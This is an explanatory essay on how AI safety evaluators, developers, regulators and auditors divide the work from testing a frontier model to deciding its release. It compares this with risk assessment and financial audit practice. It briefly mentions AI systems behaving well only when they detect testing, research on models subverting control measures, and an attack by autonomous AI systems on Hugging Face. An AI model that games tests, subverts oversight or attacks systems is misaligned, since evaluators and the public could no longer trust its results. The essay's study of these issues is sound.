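# Running the Evaluation or Giving the Verdict: How AI Safety Institutions Divide the Work

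## The steps between a test and a decision about an AI model

An AI safety assessment is an organised attempt to find out what harm an AI model could do, usually before the company that built it releases it to the public. Most of the effort goes into frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Assessors give the model tasks that resemble steps in, for example, a cyberattack or making a biological weapon, and measure how far it gets. The company must then decide whether to release the model, release it with some abilities blocked, or hold it back. Getting from the measurements to that decision takes a series of choices, and different institutions have given those choices to different people.

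Five kinds of body come up repeatedly. Developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, train and release the models, and also test their own. Government institutes are state research bodies that test models so that governments know what the technology can do; the UK's AI Security Institute is one of the largest. Private evaluators do similar work outside government. One of them, the nonprofit METR, is funded by donations but relies on developers for access to their models and for some of the credit to run them. Regulators have legal powers over companies and can order a product off the market where a law allows it. Auditors examine a company's records or practices against set criteria and sign a conclusion for outsiders to rely on. Auditing is long established in finance, but auditing of AI developers is still largely a proposal. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues,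 2026) defines it as rigorous outside verification of developers' safety and security claims, plus evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information.

### One assessment, start to finish

In a hypothetical case, a developer has finished training a model and wants to release it in four weeks. Before the release, an evaluator (an outside organisation that tests a developer's models or reviews its safety practices) will examine the model. The work has seven steps: choosing the question, designing the test, getting access, running the test, reporting the findings, judging the risk and deciding whether to release the model.

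The question in this case is whether the model would help a person with little training break into the control computers of a water utility. The developer could have chosen it. In September 2026 OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside safety assessors to work to (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A developer knows its model better than anyone, including which questions would be damaging. A government institute can draw on intelligence about real attackers, which the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists as an advantage of state bodies. An evaluator free to choose might instead ask what the model does inside the company, where staff use it before release. Whoever chooses the question also decides what goes unexamined, and readers of the final report seldom see a list of the questions that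 were dropped.

Designing the test comes next. The model can't be tried out on a real utility, so the designers use 40 "capture the flag" challenges, in which it has to find a hidden piece of text on a target computer. The AI Security Institute uses this format extensively. The designers decide whether to compare the model with novices, professionals or older models. They also set a threshold, a level fixed in advance at which a stated action is due. In this case, if the model solves 25 challenges, the developer must add safeguards before release. If the developer makes all these choices, an outsider may be left to check only how well the test was carried out. Some outside work starts from the developer's own tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, begun with an agreement in November 2026, in which the research group set out to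 examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define the measures and criteria themselves, not merely validate an approach the company has already selected.

Then the evaluator needs access to the model. With only the chat window that customers use, it might see the model decline 30 of the 40 challenges and be unable to tell whether the model lacks the skill or is obeying its safeguards. Testing a version without safeguards would settle that. Access can go much deeper. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. By default the developer decides how much access to give, because it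 controls the computers, but a regulator with a right of inspection could take that decision out of its hands.

Access also includes enough time to test. The AI Security Institute estimates that a light automated round takes one to two weeks, including checking and reporting, while a full round with domain experts, and perhaps a study of how much the model helps human volunteers, can take several weeks. If the developer in the invented case hands over the model ten days before release, it rules out the slowest and most informative tests without refusing anything.

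Running the test takes judgment, because the score depends partly on how the model is set up. On the first run the model solves 22 of the 40 challenges. An engineer then gives it better software tools and lets it retry after errors, and it solves 29. The threshold is 25, so the first run falls below it and the second above it. Practitioners call this work elicitation, and OpenAI makes the same point about what it calls the harness, the setup that lets a model use tools, keep track of information and recover from mistakes. The person who decides how hard to push the model therefore has a large say in what happens next, even without expressing any view about risk. If the engineer tunes the tools on the same challenges that produce the score, the score will overstate the model's ability, which is why the AI Security Institute keeps the tasks for tuning separate from the tasks for testing. A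 developer's own staff know the model's quirks and may get a higher score from it than outsiders could, but they have less reason to want one.

The evaluator now writes up its findings. A finding is what a test or inspection showed, stated with its conditions and uncertainty. For example, a finding would be "The model solved 29 of 40 challenges with custom tools and a six-hour limit, and 22 with standard tools; we did not test it against live defences", rather than "The model is dangerous". The draft usually goes to the developer, who may point out errors or ask for material to be redacted before publication. Brundage and colleagues would give companies a structured chance to correct facts, with protection against undue influence on the conclusions. They would also allow a redacted version for the public alongside a full one for the company's board. In some cases the developer can block the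 whole review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had this right. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But if a developer uses such a veto, the public may never learn that there was a review.

The risk judgment is the step from test findings to a conclusion about how likely and how bad a harm is, and whether it is tolerable. To get from a score of 29 out of 40 to the risk that someone poisons a town's water, somebody has to estimate how many people would try, how closely the challenges resemble a utility's real defences, how many attempts the safeguards would stop and how much damage the rest would do. Developers make this judgment in their risk reports, which are published arguments about how much risk their own models pose. An outsider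 can make part of it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. A developer that makes the whole judgment alone is deciding how much danger other people should bear for a product it profits from. A private evaluator doesn't have that motive, but it has no public mandate either. A regulator has the mandate but may lack the expertise.

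The last step is the decision on release. The decision-holder is the person or body with the power to release, restrict or stop a system, and for frontier models in late 2026 that is ordinarily the developer. OpenAI describes outside assessments as additional evidence that helps "to inform responsible deployment decisions", which OpenAI itself makes. The developer in the invented case could release the model after an unfavorable assessment or wait after a favorable one. Today a late or inconclusive assessment need not delay a release, but if a regulator had to approve each one, such an assessment would by itself keep the model off the market.

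### From raw results to a binding decision

A body outside the developer could take on almost any combination of these steps, but two roles matter most. A process steward controls how an assessment is done and reports the findings, but does not say whether the risk is acceptable. Other bodies give a verdict, a statement of whether a system, company or product is acceptable, safe enough or compliant. A single body can both control the assessment and give the verdict, and there are several roles in between. The table shows what a body in each role might publish about the invented model.

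| Form | What the body might publish | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|
| Raw results | Scores and logs for all 40 challenges, under each setup | All interpretation |
| Interpreted finding | "With good tools the model matches a junior professional on these challenges, which do not cover industrial equipment." | How likely and how bad the harm is, and whether it is tolerable |
| Recommendation | "The developer should delay release until it has stronger safeguards." | Whether to follow the advice |
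| Formal opinion | "The developer's safeguards meet the published criteria." | What to do about it |
| Binding decision | "The developer may not release this model." | Nothing, unless someone can appeal |

Familiar institutions stop at different steps. A clinical trial's data monitoring committee, an independent group, reviews the results as they accumulate and recommends whether the trial should go on. A financial auditor gives an audit opinion, in one of a few fixed forms, on whether a company's statements meet set criteria, and leaves investors to decide whether to buy the shares. The AI Security Institute, which early on judged the science too young for safety certificates, stays nearer the top of the table. METR's November review of Anthropic goes further than an interpreted finding because it states how large the risk was, but it stops some way short of ruling on whether Anthropic should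 have gone ahead.

The boundaries between these steps are less firm than a table makes them look. A recommendation to delay a release implies that the present risk is too high, even if no one states it. Where a threshold exists, a test result can also serve as a verdict. If everyone knows the limit is 25 and the evaluator publishes a result of 29, readers can see that the model exceeded it. A process steward that also sets the threshold, or decides how hard to push the model during testing, may have more influence over a release than a body that issues non-binding opinions.

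### Why the question became pressing in autumn 2026

For some years outside testers did a particular job under contract and then left. That began to change after a run of incidents in 2026, the best known being an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to work on safety, and that a number of researchers and industry leaders had come to think AI development as a whole should slow down soon. A promise to slow down gives little assurance unless outsiders can check it. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give "ongoing, employee-like access" to embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside the company, and committed Anthropic to do so whatever the others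 did. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) dates a similar pledge by Sam Altman of OpenAI to 12 September.

Both companies then acted, on different terms. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun to give such access to a team from METR, with no company veto over what the team publishes. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) puts the team at six people. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire as its assessors. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo's share is a four-month investigation by a team of six into whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them or their successors under control. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that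 safety researchers who spoke to the broadcaster thought the access was much narrower than Altman had promised.

Neither company handed over the decision to release a model. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes evaluators who share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about risk, and a company that wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions. Amodei had pointed to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Some of the evaluators have a milder version of this worry. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if findings carry little weight in development decisions.

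Legislators may soon have to choose as well. According to CalMatters' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits of AI by outside evaluators. A law that requires an audit has to define what the auditor must deliver. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have already attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement focused on doing the most good that has long been interested in AI risk. Such attacks do more damage to an evaluator that asks the public to accept its judgment than to one that publishes data for others to check.

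The central question is whether an outside body with the access and skill to examine a frontier model should only report its findings or also say whether the risk is acceptable. The best short argument for only reporting draws on Cotra and holds that, until methods for measuring the gravest risks are settled, people are better served by evidence they can weigh themselves than by a judgment they have to take on trust. The best short argument for also giving a verdict starts from a point made by Brundage and colleagues, that much of the evidence is legitimately confidential and takes an expert to interpret. If the outsiders who have seen that evidence decline to judge, the only informed judgment the public hears is the developer's.

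## Why test results do not settle how much risk is acceptable

A process steward needs to be able to report what a test found without saying whether the risk is acceptable. Simple arithmetic suggests that this is possible. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists can really do it, and US regulators of toxic chemicals spent decades trying to.

### The tolerable probability of harm

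Suppose that releasing a system brings a benefit of size B and, with probability p, also causes a harm of size L, measured in the same units. Holding the system back brings neither. Release is then worth B − pL on average, so it is better than holding back when p is below B/L. Someone who thinks the harm would be 50 times as large as the benefit can accept a probability of up to 1 in 50, or 2%, while someone who thinks it would be 200 times as large can accept only 0.5%.

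Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, applied the same reasoning to a skater on a frozen lake. The skater thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break, and he would dislike a soaking as much as he would enjoy an afternoon's skating. Weighting each outcome by its odds gives 4 − 1 = 3, so he should skate. If he disliked the soaking ten times as much, the result would be 4 − 10 = −6 and he should stay on the bank, even though neither the ice nor his estimate of the odds has changed.

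The answer also depends on whose losses L includes. Suppose a release is worth $10 million to the developer, and an accident would cost the public $1 billion, of which the developer would have to pay $100 million. B/L is then 10% for the developer but 1% for the public, even if the public values the release as highly as the developer does.

Testing can narrow the estimate of p but gives no information about B/L. Suppose the developer in the water-utility case also wants to sell its model as an agent that does routine maintenance on customers' computers. The feared failure is that the agent deletes data it should have kept. B is now the value of one finished job, and L is the loss from one such deletion. Testers run 300 independent jobs and see no failure.

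Completing 300 runs without a failure doesn't make the failure rate zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of 300 clean runs in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this chance to 5% gives p ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%. Statisticians call this a 95% upper bound because, if the true rate were any higher, a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives approximately the same bound. With this evidence, a judge who tolerates a 2% failure rate would release the agent and one who tolerates 0.5% would not, though they might agree about every fact.

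More runs could lead the two judges to agree, but the rule calls for a probability, and an upper bound is a cautious substitute for one. A tester who began by treating every failure rate as equally likely would, after 300 clean runs, put the chance of failure on the next job at 1 in 302, or about 0.33%. Even the stricter judge would approve release based on that figure. A tester who reports only the 1% bound or only the 0.33% estimate therefore helps decide whether to release, even without saying how much risk is tolerable.

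### What 300 clean runs take for granted

The bound holds only under conditions that testers can't confirm from the count. The runs have to be independent, and testers learn much less from running 30 jobs ten times each than from running 300 different jobs once. They must also notice every failure, and must have fixed the number of runs beforehand instead of stopping when the count looked good.

The test jobs also have to resemble the jobs that customers will bring. Suppose one real job in 50 is of a kind the testers never tried, and the model fails at half of those. These failures add one percentage point, so the overall failure rate could be close to 2%, which uses up the lenient judge's margin. People who want the model to fail make the mismatch worse, because they look for the jobs it handles badly.

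The model also has to behave in the test as it would in use. Unlike a rat in a toxicology study, a language model may pick up cues that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it detects those cues could pass 300 runs or 300,000, so adding runs of the same kind doesn't solve the problem.

So in AI the dispute is often about p as well as B/L. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with nuclear power and aerospace, where engineers can usually specify in advance how a system might fail and attach a probability to each step. They can't do this for general-purpose models in open-ended settings. The Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act asks developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling methods, but Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 experts, report no consensus on what those methods are. A steward that passes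 its findings on to others therefore leaves them to estimate the risk, which is hard, as well as to decide how much risk to accept.

### Whether a scientist can report without judging

The best-known argument against a clean split between running an evaluation and giving the verdict is in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953). Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

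Rudner's argument concerns accepting and rejecting hypotheses, which is part of the scientific method itself. That makes it harder to dismiss than two other arguments he knew of for a similar conclusion, that values influence which problems scientists study and that scientists have prejudices like anyone else. A defender of value-free science can place the choice of problem outside the method and treat prejudice as a fault to minimise. Even the common 5% significance level is a decision about errors, because a researcher who uses it will, over the long run, report an effect in one of every twenty cases where there is none. The 95% bound in the example follows the same convention. If the testers had wanted 99.9% confidence, their bound would have been 2.3%, and the lenient judge would also have had to refuse.

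Calling a risk "low" can also involve deciding how much risk is acceptable without stating it. When METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low, it must have had some idea of how high the risk could be and still count as low.

Jeffrey accepted much of this reasoning but concluded that if accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgment, scientists should report probabilities instead of accepting hypotheses. He imagined a test that gives some probability that a whole batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. A physician wants to give the vaccine to a child, and a veterinarian wants to give it to a pet monkey. The probability might be high enough for the monkey but too low for the child, so no single ruling on the batch can serve both. Applying the stricter standard would wrongly rule out the vaccine for the monkey. If the scientist reports the probability instead,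 the physician and the veterinarian can each apply their own B/L.

This is a good argument for process stewards. A finding about a frontier model may be useful to a hospital, an insurer and a defence ministry, but their possible losses are very different, and a verdict that suits one may mislead the others. The argument is weaker for the release decision. Jeffrey's physician and veterinarian decide separately, whereas a developer releases a model once, and the release affects people who never got to apply their own B/L. Somebody has to choose one B/L for all of them, but it doesn't follow that the tester should.

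Rudner had objected to this proposal before Jeffrey made it. He wrote that a scientist who reports that the probability is p has accepted the hypothesis that it is p, and that accepting a hypothesis requires value judgments. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. But he considered the objection one of the strongest against his view and conceded that the difficulties might be fatal to it.

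Jeffrey's position is probably logically defensible, since a person can be 80% confident that the ice will hold without first accepting a theory about their own confidence. It is harder to defend for an institution that has to publish something, because somebody there decides which data are sound, which method to use, and when the team has checked enough to print a number. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics were right about flaws in Rudner's version of the argument but makes a new case for his conclusion as it applies to scientists who advise governments, partly because public decisions differ from private ones.

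### Three readings of the same rat livers

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, applied the argument to laboratory work that comes before the final conclusion. Her example was dioxin, an industrial pollutant. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study in which they gave rats dioxin for two years and then looked for tumours. Regulators relied heavily on the liver results from the female rats.

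Pathologists have read those liver slides at least three times: for the original study, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The tumour counts differed each time. In 1990 seven pathologists could not agree on how to classify the growths, so they took a majority vote. Calling every borderline growth harmless will miss some cancers and may lead to rules that are too lax, while calling them all malignant will raise some false alarms and may make industry pay for unnecessary controls. Maine relaxed its dioxin regulation after the 1990 reading.

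Hiding each rat's dose from the pathologists is the usual way to keep their hopes from influencing their readings, but it could not work fully here. The two higher doses had caused liver damage that the pathologists could recognize, and most of the borderline growths were in those groups. Testers who read AI transcripts face a similar problem when they must decide whether an evasive answer counts as deception.

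The dose groups were also too small to show that the lowest dose was safe. Each had 50 female rats, and the lowest dose produced no significant increase in tumours. But if that dose gave cancer to one extra rat in every 100, a group of 50 would still contain no extra case about 60% of the time. The apparent safe level may only have been a dose whose effect was too small for the study to detect. Countries that assumed a safe threshold for dioxin set permitted levels roughly 100 times higher than countries, such as the US, that assumed there was none. Larger groups would have helped, but a two-year study of 200 rats cost around $3 million.

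A regulator who gets only the final estimate can't undo any of these choices, so reporting a probability doesn't fully answer Rudner. Douglas adds that because people treat what scientists say as authoritative, scientists share moral responsibility for the foreseeable results of being wrong. In her view, values may affect how much evidence to demand and which error to risk, but wanting a result to be true is never evidence for it. When the evidence leaves almost no doubt, the consequences of error hardly matter because error is so unlikely.

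The steward could also avoid relying on its own values by publishing the tumour count under both the strict and lenient readings and letting others choose. This works well when only one choice is disputed, but chemical risk assessment turned out to involve dozens of disputed choices.

### Risk assessment and risk management in US agencies

By the early 1980s, critics had challenged US government decisions on saccharin, asbestos, formaldehyde insulation and many other substances. Some reformers wanted to take scientific assessment away from the agencies that wrote the rules, so that an agency's wish to regulate or not could not influence the science. At Congress's direction, a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, studied the idea. Its report, *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), became known as the Red Book.

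The committee's chapter *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, published by the National Academies, separates risk assessment from risk management. Assessors estimate the harm by studying whether a substance can cause a disease, how the effect varies with the dose, how much of the substance people encounter, and what these findings imply for their health. Managers then compare the possible regulations and choose one, which includes deciding whether a risk is acceptable. In terms of the release rule, assessors supply p and managers supply B/L.

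But the committee did not think the assessors' remaining work was purely scientific. It described three mathematical models that other scientists had used to estimate what dose of a carcinogenic nitrosamine would give cancer to one rat in a million. The answers were 0.03, 0.04 and 2.7 parts per billion, a ninetyfold range. Experiments could not show which model was right, because even the largest animal study on record, with 24,000 animals, aimed only to find the dose that raised the tumour rate by 1%, while regulators often cared about risks between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000.

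The committee counted 38 points at which an assessor has to make a judgment, 25 in identifying a hazard and 13 in relating harm to dose. One is whether to use a best estimate or an upper confidence limit, which is the choice between 0.33% and 1% in the maintenance example. If each point offered only two options, there would be more than 270 billion combinations. No steward can publish its results under all of them, so somebody has to pick defaults. The committee concluded that policy considerations "inevitably affect, and perhaps determine" some of these choices.

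The committee therefore recommended no radical reorganisation, because the basic problem was incomplete data, which moving the assessors elsewhere would not fix. Its review of existing practice, in the National Academies' *Organizational Arrangements for Risk Assessment*, gave further reasons to doubt that reorganising would help. The workplace safety agency, OSHA, had meant to have one office assess carcinogens and another draft the standards, but it was so short of people that the same staff did both. Outside advisory panels had no legal power to make decisions, but they shared some of the agencies' authority to reach conclusions about risk.

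The committee wanted a clear distinction in people's minds and in the documents. It wanted agencies to write down their default choices in uniform guidelines, publish each assessment before the decision, and have outside scientists review it. The guidelines would still contain a policy about how cautious to be, but everybody could read it, and assessors could no longer be stricter about the chemicals the agency disliked. D. Warner North, a member of the committee, stressed in the National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993) that it had advocated a conceptual distinction, not separation, and that practice had arguably gone too far toward separation. Howard Latin quotes EPA guidelines from 1986 under which assessments should "be carried out independently from considerations of the consequences of regulatory action".

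There is still a good case for keeping the line between science and value judgments visible. Belzer (2012), in *Risk Assessment, Safety Assessment, and the Estimation of Regulatory Benefits*, points out that officials can't make sure a rule matches their intentions if they can't tell the two apart. Douglas's argument does not refute this. Officials who know that the assessors chose the cautious model whenever they had a choice can allow for it; otherwise they may add a second margin of safety on top of the first.

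### Why later committees wanted closer contact

By the 1990s, critics complained that risk assessors were carefully answering questions that decision-makers had not asked. *Understanding Risk*, published by the National Academies in 1996, uses dioxin as an example. The EPA had spent $6 million on a 2,000-page reassessment that drew on perhaps $1 billion of research, and the scientific dispute remained open. Even resolving it would have been of limited use to an official deciding whether to allow a waste incinerator, because dioxin is only one of many chemicals involved and cancer is only one of the possible harms. Residents may also ask why a town that already has several toxic sites should get another.

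The committee found the same mismatch at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The government had spent billions of dollars studying whether a store for nuclear waste would leak, but many opponents wanted to know why a state with no nuclear power plants should take the waste. The government had also not made a convincing case that it needed a permanent store yet. In East Liverpool, Ohio, officials ran test burns at a new hazardous waste incinerator to reduce uncertainty about its risks, but the controversy grew. Some neighbours feared that by the time the results came in, so much money would have gone into the plant that nobody could refuse it. People may similarly suspect that an AI assessment that starts ten days before a planned launch comes too late to stop it.

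The 1996 committee judged it "seriously deficient" to treat the description of risk as a summary that experts write at the end. It wanted officials and affected citizens to help decide at the start what the experts should study. But it thought most decisions need little of this involvement, and the public had trusted the bodies responsible for airline and car safety for decades without understanding the technology.

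The National Research Council's *Science and Decisions* (2009), the report of a third committee, kept the 1983 concepts but placed them within a wider decision-making process, partly because assessments were delayed. Occupational Health & Safety's *Panel Calls for Changes to EPA's Risk Assessments* (2008) reported that the assessment of trichloroethylene, a chemical linked to cancer, had been under way since the 1980s and was not due until 2010, and that officials often had to make decisions without finished assessments. In the planning step that the National Academies describe, the officials responsible for the decision work with the assessors to set out the goals, the options and how complex the assessment needs to be.

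Testers need to know what failure rate the release rule tolerates before they can decide how many runs to do. About 150 runs without a failure are enough to show, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 2%, but showing that it is below 0.5% takes about 600. Testers who don't know the tolerance may stop too early or keep testing longer than necessary.

The advice doesn't apply directly to AI, because the official who met with the chemical assessors worked for a public agency, while the decision-holder for a frontier model is usually the company that wants to sell it. Bringing assessors closer to that company may produce more useful tests, but it also gives an interested party a say in what the assessors look for. The parties who bear L also need a place in the planning, or someone to represent them.

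### How far a steward can stay out of the judgment

A steward can leave the last comparison to others. In the maintenance example, it can publish the 300 runs, the conditions and the bound, and add that this is enough for anyone who tolerates 2% but not 0.5%, without judging which tolerance is right. But it has already influenced the outcome by choosing how many runs to do, as the figures below show for tests with no failures.

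| Clean runs | 95% upper bound | 99% upper bound | Who releases, going by the 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.5% | Neither judge |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.5% | The judge who tolerates 2% |
| 600 | Just under 0.5% | 0.8% | Both |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% | Both |

If the budget had covered only 100 runs, neither judge would have allowed the agent on the market, however well it performed. For a harm so grave that people would tolerate only a one-in-a-million chance of it, the testers would need about three million runs without a failure, which makes direct testing of this kind impractical.

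The choice of which harms to test for matters at least as much. The testers looked only for wiped data, so the agent could have copied customers' passwords into a public log in all 300 runs and still have a perfect record. Readers can't include a harm in their risk calculation if nobody measured it, and in practice they may treat its probability as zero.

The steward must also decide what counts as a failure worth reporting. Suppose that in three of the 300 runs the agent deleted files and then restored them from a backup. If the steward counts only permanent losses, it reports no failures and a bound of 1%. If it counts all deletions, it reports three failures and a bound of about 2.6%, and the judge who tolerates 2% now refuses. The steward can fix the definition before the runs begin, consult the people who would lose the files, and publish the count both ways. It must still choose a definition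 for the headline, and that choice will favour either approval or refusal.

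## How financial auditors give an opinion under rules others write

The testers of the maintenance agent had to define failure themselves. Financial auditors seldom have to, because other bodies have already written down what correct accounts look like and, in outline, how to check them. The auditor is an outsider who sees the confidential records and gives the verdict but doesn't own the procedure, which is the reverse of the process steward's role.

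### From the company's accounts to the auditor's opinion

A company's managers prepare its financial statements, which set out what it owns, owes and has earned. They remain responsible for the statements after the audit. A standard-setter writes the criteria for the statements. In the US this is the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body whose rules cover, for example, when a company may count a sale as revenue. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the rules on how to audit listed companies, and the markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), must approve them.

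Auditors can't check every invoice, so early in the work they set a materiality level, the size of error that would probably matter to a reasonable investor. A common starting point is 5% of profit before tax, or $10 million on a profit of $200 million. Because small errors add up, auditors plan their tests around a lower figure, perhaps $7 million. They then ask banks to confirm balances, watch staff count the stock and trace a sample of sales to deliveries. Materiality resembles the tolerable failure rate in the maintenance example, except that auditors choose it for readers they never meet. Auditors of listed companies publish the figure in Britain but usually not in the United States.

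The auditor ends by signing one of four opinions. The examples below assume the $10 million level.

| Opinion | The auditor's conclusion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified, or "clean" | The statements give a fair picture in all material respects | The remaining errors total $4 million |
| Qualified | The picture is fair except for a stated problem | The company overvalues its stock by $15 million, and the rest is sound |
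| Adverse | The statements do not give a fair picture | The company leaves out a subsidiary that lost $150 million |
| Disclaimer | The auditor cannot give an opinion | A fire destroyed most of the sales records |

Auditors give a qualified opinion when a material error is confined to one part of the accounts, and an adverse opinion when it distorts the whole. They can also give a qualified opinion when evidence is missing, if the gap is small enough to isolate.

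Investors in US listed companies rarely see any opinion on the accounts but a clean one, because the SEC generally refuses filings that carry any of the other three. A finance director who disputes a $15 million correction therefore has a strong reason to give way. This is a good practical argument for letting the outsider give the verdict, because the threat of a bad opinion can lead a company to correct its accounts before anyone else reads them. But the threat works only because the SEC attached a consequence to the opinion. It also leaves readers with thousands of nearly identical clean opinions and little idea which companies had to be persuaded to make corrections.

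### What a clean opinion does not promise

An auditor who signs a clean opinion offers "reasonable assurance", a high level of confidence but not certainty. The opinion doesn't cover whether the company is well run or whether its shares are worth their price. A company can lose a lot of money and still get a clean opinion if it reports the loss correctly. Auditors must warn readers when they have substantial doubt that a company will survive the coming year, but the lack of a warning doesn't mean they predict it will survive. They must also plan their work to catch material fraud, though even a competent audit can miss fraud that involves forged documents or colluding managers.

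Many readers take a clean opinion to mean more than this. Brundage and colleagues describe a persistent "expectations gap" between the public's belief that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud and the auditor's more modest job. Clearer wording might close part of the gap, but the rest is harder to close because investors want to know whether their money is safe, which auditors aren't asked to assess. Likewise, if an AI auditor reported that a developer had followed its safety policy, readers would probably conclude that the model was safe.

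Some of the public's disappointment has nothing to do with misreading. Auditors sometimes do less than the rules require.

### Enron and the board that inspects auditors

Companies choose and pay their auditors, so an auditor who insists on an unwelcome correction may lose the client. Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron. In 2000 it earned $25 million from the audit and $27 million from consulting and other work for the company. In 1997 Andersen had found $51 million of errors that it wanted Enron to correct. Enron refused, and Andersen let the errors stand as immaterial. Enron's reported profit that year was only $105 million, but Andersen had compared the errors with what it regarded as a normal year's profit. Detailed accounting rules did not prevent this, because the auditor could still decide which errors were material.

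Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, weeks after it lowered the profits it had reported for earlier years by nearly $600 million. In 2002 a jury convicted its auditor, Arthur Andersen, of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, after the firm had already collapsed.

Brundage and colleagues take Enron as a warning about auditors who depend on a few large clients, and cite rules elsewhere that limit any one client to 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. Enron's auditor, Andersen, would have easily met either limit, since Enron's $52 million in fees was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue. The pressure fell on the Houston partners who handled the account. A rule about an AI evaluator's total income could similarly leave unaddressed the pressure on a team whose careers depend on access to one developer.

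Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which created the PCAOB and ended the profession's self-regulation of listed-company audits. The board registers audit firms, writes auditing standards, inspects firms' work and can fine them. The act also restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to the companies they audit, but those companies still hire and pay their auditors.

PCAOB inspectors check whether an auditor gathered enough evidence for the opinion it signed, but they don't repeat the audit or issue their own opinion on the accounts. If the evidence was insufficient, they record what the board calls a Part I.A deficiency. In its report on Deloitte, the PCAOB (2026) cautions that such a deficiency does not necessarily mean that the audited company's accounts are materially wrong.

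The latest reports on the six largest firms came out on 13 August 2026 and cover inspections in 2025. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give these shares of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
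| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| These "Big Four" combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

Inspectors looked at 64 audits at each of the Big Four in 2025, so the combined 8% is about 20 of 256 audits. Inspectors choose most audits because the work seems risky, so the figure is not an estimate for all audits. The rate was higher in other inspections. Regulators around the world reported at least one finding in 35% of the audits they inspected in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) put the share at 66% for audits of US brokerage firms.

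The Big Four's fall from 20% to 8% may reflect better audits. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, is sceptical in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). He puts the odds that chance explains the fall at 1 in 14,000 and calculates that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%. Firms can contest draft findings in private, and Kramer suspects that the board or the SEC removed some, though he admits this is speculation. A change in which audits the inspectors picked could also have lowered the rate.

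Outsiders can't settle the matter because the law keeps the drafts confidential. The law also lets the board publish criticism of a firm's quality controls only if the firm fails to fix the problem within 12 months, as the PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on KPMG.

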